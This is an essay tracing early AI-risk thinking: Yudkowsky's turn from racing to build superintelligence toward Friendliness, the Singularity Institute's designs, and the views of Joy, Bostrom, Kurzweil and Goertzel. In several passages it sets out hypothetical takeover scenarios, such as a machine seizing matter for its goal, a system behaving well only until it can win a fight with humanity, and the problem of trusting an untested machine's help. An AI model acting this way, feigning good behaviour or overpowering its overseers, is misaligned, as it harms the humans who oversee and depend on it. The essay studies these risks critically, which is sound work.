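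Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested that the two sides disagreed about how quickly the Singularity would develop. If an AI can become a superintelligence in an afternoon, no agency will intervene in time, though one could still decide beforehand who may start such an AI. Hibbard concluded that the Institute had contempt for the democratic process. Goertzel had his own doubts about the design, although the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* include his praise for it. In an essay the year before, he had objected that the design creates an artificial hierarchy of values, and he proposed a network of values that an AI would acquire partly through experience.

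The quarrel did not last. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings and activities, that in 2012 he published a note on an error in a column he had written in 2001. That December the Institute gave him its prize for the best safety paper at a conference, and he became a research associate at the Institute.

### A design that did not last

Yudkowsky later judged the 2001 design obsolete. By December 2005 the Institute had a newer theory, Collective Volition, which Hibbard was already criticising. The Institute's 2010 paper reflects how much its thinking had changed.

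Yudkowsky and colleagues kept the central idea that a safe AI must itself want to be Friendly, rather than have a separate conscience restraining its other wishes. They compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. They still expected an AI to learn values by observing people and asking them questions, but they now stressed that human values are extremely complicated in ways people can't see by introspection. They suggested programming the AI to do what people would have told it to if they had known everything it knew. Their list of key ideas doesn't include shapers, causal validity or the treatment of programmers' statements as evidence, but the list is short.

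They also asked for something that the 2001 design had not provided, which was a strong guarantee about the AI's motives through every change to its own code. They pointed out that an AI might have to make a million changes, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. If each change independently carried a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

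1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,

or about 63%. An AI that usually notices and repairs its mistakes, as the one in *Creating Friendly AI* was meant to do, would lower the risk from each change. It would also need to be sure that no change damaged its ability to notice them.

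## Why Yudkowsky gave up the earlier view

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he saw no need to make it care about them. Within about three years he believed this plan would have killed everyone. He described the change in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. He refers to his younger selves there in the third person and adds a year to each name, so "Eliezer1997" holds views that "Eliezer2001" has begun to doubt.

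Yudkowsky's earlier view rested on three claims, which he gave up one at a time. The first was that a superintelligence would discover what was right, if anything was, and do it. The second was that if nothing was right, it didn't matter what the machine did. The third was that people had to build it quickly, before nanotechnology killed them.

The posts are a memoir, and Yudkowsky wrote them with firm opinions about what his mistakes had taught him. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he couldn't stand to read his old writing and wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". Much of what he wrote at the time survives, so readers can check his account against it.

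### A new reason for the old plan

Yudkowsky's confidence went back to childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* at age nine, Jerry Pournelle's reply to writers who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He came away seeing history as a struggle in which scientists and engineers raise living standards while theologians, politicians and vested interests try to stop them. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of wanting applause or of wanting to regulate it out of existence.

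Some evidence supported this attitude. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the slow approval of medicines in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year while causing at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. But after a bad drug reaches the market, doctors can count the victims and withdraw it. The record of past technologies includes only disasters that somebody survived, so it is a poor guide to a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

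Yudkowsky began to see this in about 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that defence would be easy and talked about unassailable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the argument, he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

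Yudkowsky concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He was already planning to rush ahead with AI, so this only gave him another reason to do so.

### A small doubt in 2000

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the doubt that mattered came in 2000 and seemed trivial. Yudkowsky wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His premises gave an easy answer, because if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But anyone with that preference would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected it. He had thought his argument left the peoples of the world nothing to fight about, but he now saw that they could fight over this.

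Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die, whatever the truth about ethics, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money while ignoring that. His rule was to be ready to have his thoughts broadcast to the world without embarrassment. So he began to work out a morality that programmers could write into an AI as a fallback, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic.

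He thus gave up the claim that nothing is at stake if life has no objective meaning. He still thought of Friendliness as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. But he had given that event a value of zero in his old calculation, so even this small concession could reverse the result.

Yudkowsky later thought his reasons mattered much less than the work they led to. For the first time he was trying to explain how a programmer would give a machine a morality, and he could no longer leave the hard part to a "mysterious essence of rightness".

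### What the old argument had assumed

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reviewed the flaws in the argument from objective meaning, including a mathematical one. He had thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, and that a meaningless universe has none of. But only differences in utility affect a decision. If every outcome has a utility of 100, the choice matters no more than if every outcome has a utility of zero. A case drops out of the calculation when the person choosing is indifferent between the outcomes, not when the outcomes lack inherent value.

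Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that understands it. His other mistake was to assume, without noticing, that whatever could move every possible mind was what people mean by "right". But torture could be wrong even if no argument against it would persuade every possible mind, and an argument that did persuade every mind might recommend something horrible.

Yudkowsky had known the standard objection that an "ought" can only follow from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. He guessed that morality, existence and consciousness were linked mysteries beyond human understanding, perhaps involving new physics, and that a superintelligence was needed to solve them. The comparison with causes shows at most that this type of objection can go wrong. It gives no reason to think that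 a superintelligence would find an "ought". Hibbard raised much the same objection in his dispute with the Institute, as his *SIAI critique* records.

A reader of the 2008 posts who had once shared the old view pointed out another difficulty. Anyone who programs a machine to search for objective morality has to specify what would count as finding it, so the programmer can't leave the whole question to the machine.

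### An optimiser without a mind

Until about 2002, Yudkowsky believed that a clever enough machine would do what is right. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he gave up this view. He had been writing a paper that contrasted blind natural selection with human foresight. When a draft appeared online, Emil Gilliam pointed out that the AI in it looked rather like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too difficult for people to build. He later called this an excuse, and compared it to someone who doesn't understand flight supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

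Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. Its central device was a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen without thought or evolution. If outcome C was bound to happen, then so was B, which led to C, and so was A, which led to B. This imaginary device, like human intelligence and natural selection, "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

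Someone who set such a device to make him rich might get the money through a relative's death, as with the monkey's paw in Wiener's lecture. Nobody would expect the device to realise that he hadn't wanted that, or to question whether money is worth having. But people do expect such second thoughts from anything they call intelligent. Yudkowsky decided that the word "goal" had misled him, because it invites people to imagine an agent that wants things as they do.

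Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of possible actions and a function that scores those results. Improving the model makes the AI better at getting high scores but does not correct the function. A superintelligence would therefore pursue whatever outcomes its function scored highly, and greater intelligence would not make it benevolent.

This also changed his view of what his design from the 1990s would have done. In 1998 he had expected a failure to leave the machine inert. He now thought the machine would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything it could reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He didn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to fill in. A machine that doesn't yet know what is worth doing can still work out that computers and energy will probably help. If there is no answer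 to find, it may go on collecting them forever.

### Whether every mind is an optimiser

A commenter called Roko thought Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic about optimisation. He imagined a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them endlessly. No values assigned to the two states explain the switching, since a program that preferred A would stay in A. Another reader replied that one could assign the value 1 to the whole history of switching and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that, on this definition, every agent trivially maximises something.

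Roko was right that the definition would then be empty, but Yudkowsky's idea requires more than values that happen to fit the behaviour. A chess program reaches a winning position from many starting points, even when an opponent tries to stop it, whereas the switching program would do nothing to restore its pattern if somebody cut a wire. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't regard humans as maximisers of expected utility either, but that "the insight is the insight".

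The old plan assumed that no sufficiently clever machine would pursue a worthless goal to the end. The possibility of one such machine is enough to refute that assumption, so Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't require every mind to be an optimiser. His later pessimism depends on a further argument that the machines people actually build will behave this way.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the final break to late 2002. He had worked on Friendliness for two years, but his strategy had changed little. He still wanted the Institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money, and he still repeated his old arguments against regulation. In hindsight, he thought admitting the mistake gradually had made things worse, because after each small concession he had time to find a new justification for the same plan.

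Yudkowsky attributed this to never really having believed that he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt, knowing that a crash could kill him but not feeling that it is allowed to happen. Yudkowsky always wore a seat belt himself, but he had thought of the future as indestructible.

Until then, Yudkowsky had judged his plan against its rivals. He thought he should go ahead if he was more careful than other AI researchers and AI was less dangerous than nanotechnology. Now he saw that he "was not being graded on a curve". If a careless project has a 1% chance of producing a safe superintelligence and a careful one has a 5% chance, the careful project is five times as likely to succeed but still has a 95% chance of ending in disaster.

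Those figures are invented, but Yudkowsky had a reason to expect low ones. He thought safe designs were a very small fraction of the possible ones. When he tried to explain this, people asked how he could be sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. A design that was nearly right might also be no better than one that was badly wrong. If a machine's scoring function includes nearly everything people value but leaves out their freedom to refuse, a powerful optimiser will sacrifice all of that freedom for a slight gain in anything the function includes.

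He therefore gave up the claim that the shortage of time justified using the best plan available. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". Saying "I don't know how to do this yet" lost him status, because other AI researchers respected people who were ready to write code, or who at least said they would be once they had funding.

Samantha Atkins, a programmer from the same circle, doubted that any human could be completely certain that a design was safe. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't asking for a probability of 1. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant in the machine, a mathematical proof that the machine had this property at the start if its chips worked properly, and a formal account of what would happen when it modified itself. Even so, if the statement left out something people care about, the proof would guarantee only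 that the machine came close to what they wanted.

### Losing the race

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. Others would therefore build it before a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first, he argued, so that group's work was unlikely to affect the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome will be good. Carl Shulman thought it could sometimes make sense to cut precautions to beat someone more reckless, but that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way.

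Shulman's answer is the best of these. Suppose that a team could launch today with a 20% chance of a good outcome, and that its only rival has a 5% chance. If the team waits and does more safety work, there is a 50% chance that the rival launches first. The chance of a good outcome if the team waits is then

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × q,

where q is the team's own chance after the extra work. This is better than 20% only if q is above 35%. A team that expected to reach only 30% should launch now, dreadful as the odds are.

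Yudkowsky's rule forbids that launch, so it doesn't follow from expected value alone. It makes more sense as protection against self-deception. If the team's real chance today is 1%, but optimism leads it to estimate 20%, then waiting is better even if the extra work achieves nothing, because the rival would do better than the team. Yudkowsky thought he had once been in roughly that position, having argued carefully for tolerating a risk that would have killed him.

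### Memory and the record

Documents from the time confirm the outline of his account. He began work on Friendliness in 2000, and his 2008 posts describe the argument from meaning much as he published it in the 1990s.

In two places, Yudkowsky makes his younger self sound more naive than he was. Looking back, he recalled treating any movement towards superintelligence as good and seeing no danger in it. But in September 1998 he had written that superintelligences might take people apart for spare atoms, though he had ruled out that they could be wrong to do so.

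The posts also make his 2001 views sound more backward than they appear in the text he published that year. He remembered treating Friendliness as a backup for the unlikely case that life was meaningless, and not knowing whether a superintelligence could spend the future making paperclips. In *Creating Friendly AI*, however, Friendliness was the AI's only supergoal, and in the abstract Yudkowsky already treated whether an AI would be "helpful or hostile" as an open question. A reader who had followed his work commented in 2008 that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky thought, and recalled "intense relief" when the document came out. Yudkowsky's private convictions may have lagged behind his writing, but his published position had changed a lot by June 2001.

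In the memoir, Yudkowsky also gave critics less credit than they deserved. He traced the idea of a mindless optimiser to his own unfinished story, but Bostrom had described a superintelligence devoted to park benches in 1998, in a discussion Yudkowsky took part in. There is no reason to think he was hiding this. People often hear an argument years before they understand it, and he admitted that he had been good at refuting other people's positions but had never applied the same standard to his own.

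The break of late 2002 is much harder to find in his writing from the time. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. Since nobody would, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", the Institute concentrated on AI. The interest in a different route fits somebody who has just lost faith in his plan, but treating Moore's Law as a deadline belongs to his earlier thinking. The commenter couldn't tell whether the message came before or after the break, and its contents don't show which.

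When Hibbard attacked the Institute's guidelines on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, the Institute's supporters defended them and didn't say that Yudkowsky had stopped believing in the strategy behind them. The late 2002 date therefore rests mainly on his memory. It is plausible, and his two accounts roughly agree. In one, he says he had avoided the truth for six years, which points to 2002 if counted from the start of his writings in 1996. In the other, he says he missed the flaw in his 1997 design for six years, which would point to 2003.

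### Why some histories say 2005

The Institute was already researching AI's risks in 2001, when it published *Creating Friendly AI* and its guidelines. Some histories, including Wikipedia's article on MIRI, say that it started out trying to speed up AI and turned to the risks in 2005. That date is too late for the Institute's research and, on any reading of the evidence, for Yudkowsky's change of mind.

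Writers who date the change of purpose to 2005 have probably confused it with the Institute's move to Silicon Valley that year. In 2001 the Institute studied the danger but still intended to build the machine as soon as it could afford to, so somebody who looked only at its plans could fairly say that it hadn't changed its purpose yet. By the end of 2005 it had also replaced the 2001 design with Collective Volition. The best dates are 2000 to 2001 for when Friendliness became the Institute's subject, and about late 2002 for when Yudkowsky decided that he wasn't ready to build anything.

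### One certainty for another

Yudkowsky was once sure that superintelligence would turn out well, and later became almost as sure that it would turn out badly. A critic could say that he reversed his forecast and was still overconfident. In 2008, one reader asked him how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022, argued that his mixed record of dramatic forecasts was a reason to defer less to his estimates of AI risk. Its author later said, reflecting on the discussion, that a second version should either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

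Yudkowsky saw the danger of simply reversing an error. In *Raised in Technophilia* he wrote that one of his fundamental flaws had been to think he would be on the good side if he avoided everything the bad side did. He told Legg that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", but thought he could still learn from the AI researchers who wanted to proceed without understanding even the basic problems.

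Yudkowsky's main reply is that it takes less knowledge to be confident of a bad outcome than of a good one. A person needs detailed knowledge to be sure of winning a lottery, but only needs to know the number of tickets to be nearly sure of losing. He thought that ignorance about how to build a good superintelligence was likewise a reason to expect a bad one.

This answer is good if a machine's goals are picked at random, like a lottery number, but the builders of an AI try to give it good goals, and they can test it and try again. How likely they are to fail depends on how well they can set those goals and how much room for error they have. The lesson that nothing in nature prevents people from being killed justifies caution, but it doesn't show that they will be killed. Being nearly certain of that would require evidence about the methods that people will actually use to build AI.

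Goertzel made a similar complaint about the Institute's "Scary Idea". He accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but he had found no clear argument that an AI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly destroy humanity. He assembled one from the Institute's writings, and each of its steps was only probable. Three steps that are each 80% likely give a combined probability of about 51%, which is an alarming chance of extinction but far from certainty.

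### The position in 2025

Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They call for an international halt. Their argument starts from the fact that companies train a huge network until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can yet tell what goals it has really acquired. They think a superintelligence trained this way would probably have strange goals, and people would be an obstacle to achieving them.

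This supplies the evidence about methods that the 2008 posts lacked. The claim is still conditional, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligence good, not that it must be bad. They also don't expect every new model to be fatal. In 2023 Yudkowsky told an interviewer that GPT-5 would more likely than not leave the world intact, so its release without catastrophe is not evidence against the book.

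In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier (2025) objected that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn what goes wrong in weaker systems and use this to fix stronger ones. That would undermine the comparison with a lottery, since a player who sees how each ticket missed can choose a better one.

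Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first machine strong enough to win a fight with humanity, and people can't rehearse for that on weaker machines. A system that behaved well because it had no alternative might behave differently once it had one. But this shows only that the last step is untested. Engineers often rely on things they have tested only under milder conditions, and whether they can do so here depends on how much a machine changes when it becomes able to win. If it changes little, years of work on weaker systems could make success likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty is therefore justified only if the lessons from those systems mostly fail to carry over, and they have much weaker evidence for that than for the claim that today's developers don't know what their systems want.

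## Joy, Bostrom and those who stayed optimistic

Like Yudkowsky, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed around 2000. Wired magazine published his long warning in April of that year, while Yudkowsky was still planning to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. Over the next three years the philosopher Nick Bostrom moved from forecasting superintelligence to arguing that humanity's future might depend on a superintelligence's goals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel knew much the same arguments but remained optimists.

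### What Joy was afraid of

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil was telling Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. It describes two futures, neither of which requires a malicious machine. In one, machines make better decisions than people, so people hand over more and more of them. Eventually the decisions become too complicated for people to make themselves, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend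 of Joy's, but Joy still thought the reasoning had some merit.

Joy found support for it in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compared people to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years after North and South America joined. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He expected taxes to prevent this for a while, and regarded the robots as humanity's descendants. Joy replied that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

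Joy's main argument concerned self-replication, which he thought made robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology more dangerous than earlier technologies. A bomb explodes once, but a device that copies itself every hour becomes almost 17 million devices within a day. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and, at least at first, closely guarded information. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so that small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction. His pessimism also came from 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, which had convinced him that people overestimate their ability to design things.

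### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Joy considered three responses. People could leave Earth, but most would stay behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. They could build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but a shield that powerful might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international conventions that followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to blow the whistle on their colleagues.

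Joy's list does not include giving the machines good goals, which Yudkowsky began to work on that September. Good goals would have only partly addressed Joy's concerns, because a terrorist with an engineered virus is dangerous whatever goals an AI has.

The optimists usually replied that relinquishment could not work. Vinge and Yudkowsky both argued that a ban would only leave the technology to somebody else. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had argued that every step towards superintelligence brings large economic rewards, so its opponents would find no natural point at which to stop it. He thought that profit, curiosity or ideology might defeat any collective ban, even if nobody could show that the machines would be safe.

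Joy's precedent doesn't do much to answer this objection. In the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, governments gave up weapons that many of them considered of little military use, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up medicines and profits. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

But the reply shows only that some people would evade a ban. A ban may still be worth having if it delays the most dangerous work or leaves fewer projects able to do it. Joy was also too pessimistic about enforcement in the case of AI. He expected the new technologies not to need large facilities, but companies train their most capable AI systems in enormous data centres, which are far easier to find than a small biology laboratory.

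John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid took a different view in their reply to Joy. They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true, which is a good reason to distrust confident stories about the future. That doesn't justify worrying less, though, because people worked hard to avoid nuclear war, and if they had failed, there might be nobody left to make the comparison.

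### Bostrom's change of subject

Bostrom, a Swede, belonged to the same circle as Yudkowsky. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he joined the Extropians in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky often wrote to him. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied large threats to humanity until it closed in 2024.

Bostrom's 1998 paper is mainly about hardware. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to estimate that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's work on the retina suggested a lower figure of 10¹⁴. Bostrom extended the trend in supercomputers and expected them to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate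 them.

In later postscripts, he noted that an IBM machine had passed the lower figure by October 2005, but reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the century, and that he gave it a probability of less than 50% by 2033.

The paper devotes one sentence to the machines' goals. Bostrom wrote that whether programmers could guarantee an obedient, or at least harmless, superintelligence was "a contentious topic." He thought people would build one if such a guarantee were possible, and probably even if it weren't. The answer made little difference to his forecast, so he didn't pursue it. He was already aware of the danger, though, and in the same year he described a superintelligence that wanted only park benches.

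By 2001 Bostrom was writing about the danger of superintelligence. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed threats that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. One of these threats was badly programmed superintelligence, in which people mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to destroy them. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

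The mistake is turning a subgoal into a supergoal, which Yudkowsky warned programmers against in 2001. People want the problem solved because the answer would be useful to them, so they have a reason to stop if solving it would kill them. A machine that values the solution for its own sake does not have that reason. Even after it finds an answer, more computers would make it slightly more certain that the answer is right.

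### A friendly top goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that because the first superintelligence might be able to overcome all opposition, its makers should give it philanthropic values, and "its top goal should be friendliness". He left open how to define friendliness and build it in, but thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits.

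He described three ways the machine's makers could fail. They might build it to serve only themselves, as the elite in Kaczynski's second future would. They might make a technical error that leads the machine to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Or they might get a world that looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The last may be the hardest to prevent, because the people giving the instructions would approve of the result until it was too late.

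Like Good, Bostrom wanted to consult the machine. He suggested asking it how people would judge outcomes if they were more intelligent and had thought about them for a very long time. But he insisted that its makers still had to choose its first goals carefully. Good's 1982 plan was to ask the machine about ethics before making it ethical, whereas Bostrom wanted the machine to care about people before it worked out the details.

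Bostrom also argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because it would judge any change to its top goal by the goal it already had. He noted that this argument may not apply to people, because their drives compete, and saw that as a good reason to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal.

Bostrom's argument is sound for deliberate changes to a machine's goal, but a mistaken goal would last just as well. That is why Yudkowsky wanted the machine to regard its goal as open to correction. The argument also assumes that the machine has a clearly defined goal. Today's developers don't write goals into their systems, so Bostrom's reassurance may not apply to those systems.

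Bostrom's paper is only partly independent evidence that the worry had spread beyond the Singularity Institute. It cites *Creating Friendly AI* in its sentence about friendliness. Goertzel (2015) also wrote, in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, that Yudkowsky had already expressed every big idea in Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Joy is better evidence that somebody could become similarly alarmed for different reasons, because he was thinking mostly about replication and misuse.

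### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom opposed putting off superintelligence indefinitely. He thought somebody would probably build it eventually if it was possible, so humanity would have to take the risk anyway. A superintelligence could then help with other threats, such as war fought with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky had wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology for the same reason, and in 1965 Good had written that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

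With invented numbers, suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is 80% if superintelligence comes first, and

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

if nanotechnology does. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky on both dates. If the extra years of preparation lowered its risk from 20% to 10%, the second route would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, slightly better than the first.

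Great care takes time, so the two halves of Bostrom's advice are in tension. He doesn't say in the paper how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom took up that question 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

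His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

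which holds for any x below about 97%. The size of the promised gain does most of the work. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same sum would allow a risk of up to 33%.

The comparison changes if people can wait while researchers make the machine safer. In most of the cases Bostrom calculated, the best delay was at most a few years, though it was longer when the risk started high and fell slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. The best delay was usually somewhat longer when he modelled people who value distant years less or who dislike gambling with their lives.

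The model overstates the harm of a short delay. It treats a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, if a launch today carries a 20% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At the real rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 19.4%. The discrepancy shrinks for longer delays, because today's population ages in the meantime.

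The paper's most practical advice is to pause late. For many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving fast until researchers have a system that is ready to become a superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers can work only on the system's predecessors until they have it, when they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months after that and then more slowly. Using the system to help make itself safe revives Good's 1965 proviso, including the difficulty that people need honest help from a machine they can't yet trust.

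A pause at that point also requires a developer who is in a position to pause. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing and lists many ways a pause could backfire. Some parties might cheat, work might move into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Computers would also keep improving, perhaps until dangerous systems could run on consumer hardware, which would make enforcement as difficult as Joy had feared.

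Above all, the paper counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed even very long delays could be worthwhile for a small reduction in that risk. In a preface to the version he posted online, he says he had planned to analyse the question from that side as well, but set it aside because the text was already so long. When a reader on LessWrong complained that people would quote the paper loosely in support of acceleration, he replied that he did not endorse its standpoint all things considered.

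The reader had a point. Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström also read it as a case for acceleration in *Full speed ahead*. He finds acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and, at 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, because a patient decides about his own operation but a launch would affect everybody. On Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He treats this as a reason to give extra weight to those who are worse off, which usually favours speed. But it is also a reason to ask them what they want, and plenty of old people would refuse a gamble that might kill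 their grandchildren.

### Kurzweil and merging with the machines

Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. Joy says *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes a utopia in which humans gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. Kurzweil has kept this view, and subtitled his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, "When We Merge with AI". Goertzel reports that Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

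Kurzweil was less certain of success than his reputation suggests. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Those odds allow for a nearly 50 percent chance of failure. His optimism was mainly about how good the future would be if people reached it.

Merging with machines would make Friendliness less important for the same reason that Vinge's proposal to amplify human intelligence would. It also has a similar weakness, because enhanced people would have to keep up with machines that have no human part. Kurzweil's forecast allows 16 years for merging. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would leave no time to merge. Goertzel, though an optimist, also expected this step to take much less than 16 years.

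Joy doubted that anyone who merged with machines would still be human in any sense that matters. When he put his worries to Danny Hillis, the computer designer who co-founded Thinking Machines, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. They probably would, but people can get used to many things they would have been right to refuse. Gradual change is reassuring only if it gives people chances to stop, and Kaczynski's first future also comes about gradually.

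### Goertzel on the possible and the likely

Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2015 article. He agreed that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people, perhaps soon after reaching human level. But he thought Bostrom, like the Institute in arguing for its "Scary Idea", had shown that a catastrophe was possible and then written as if it were likely.

One of Goertzel's targets was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel objected to "in principle". He wrote that, by the laws of thermodynamics, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent machines are likely to have in practice. Most possible minds may care nothing for people, but engineers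 build, teach and work with a mind rather than picking one at random, and its descendants develop from the mind they shaped.

That answers Yudkowsky's comparison with a lottery, but not the thesis itself. Bostrom needs the thesis only to refute the claim that a sufficiently clever machine must be kind.

Goertzel made a similar objection to Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents will want to preserve themselves and their goals and to acquire resources. He argued that nobody knows whether that means 90% of the minds people might realistically build, or 1%. He suspected that people were projecting their own instincts onto machines, like a dog that expects every future super-dog to want meat and a run in the fields. He added that the winners of a struggle between machines might be those that freely designed very different successors, without caring whether their own identity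 or goals survived.

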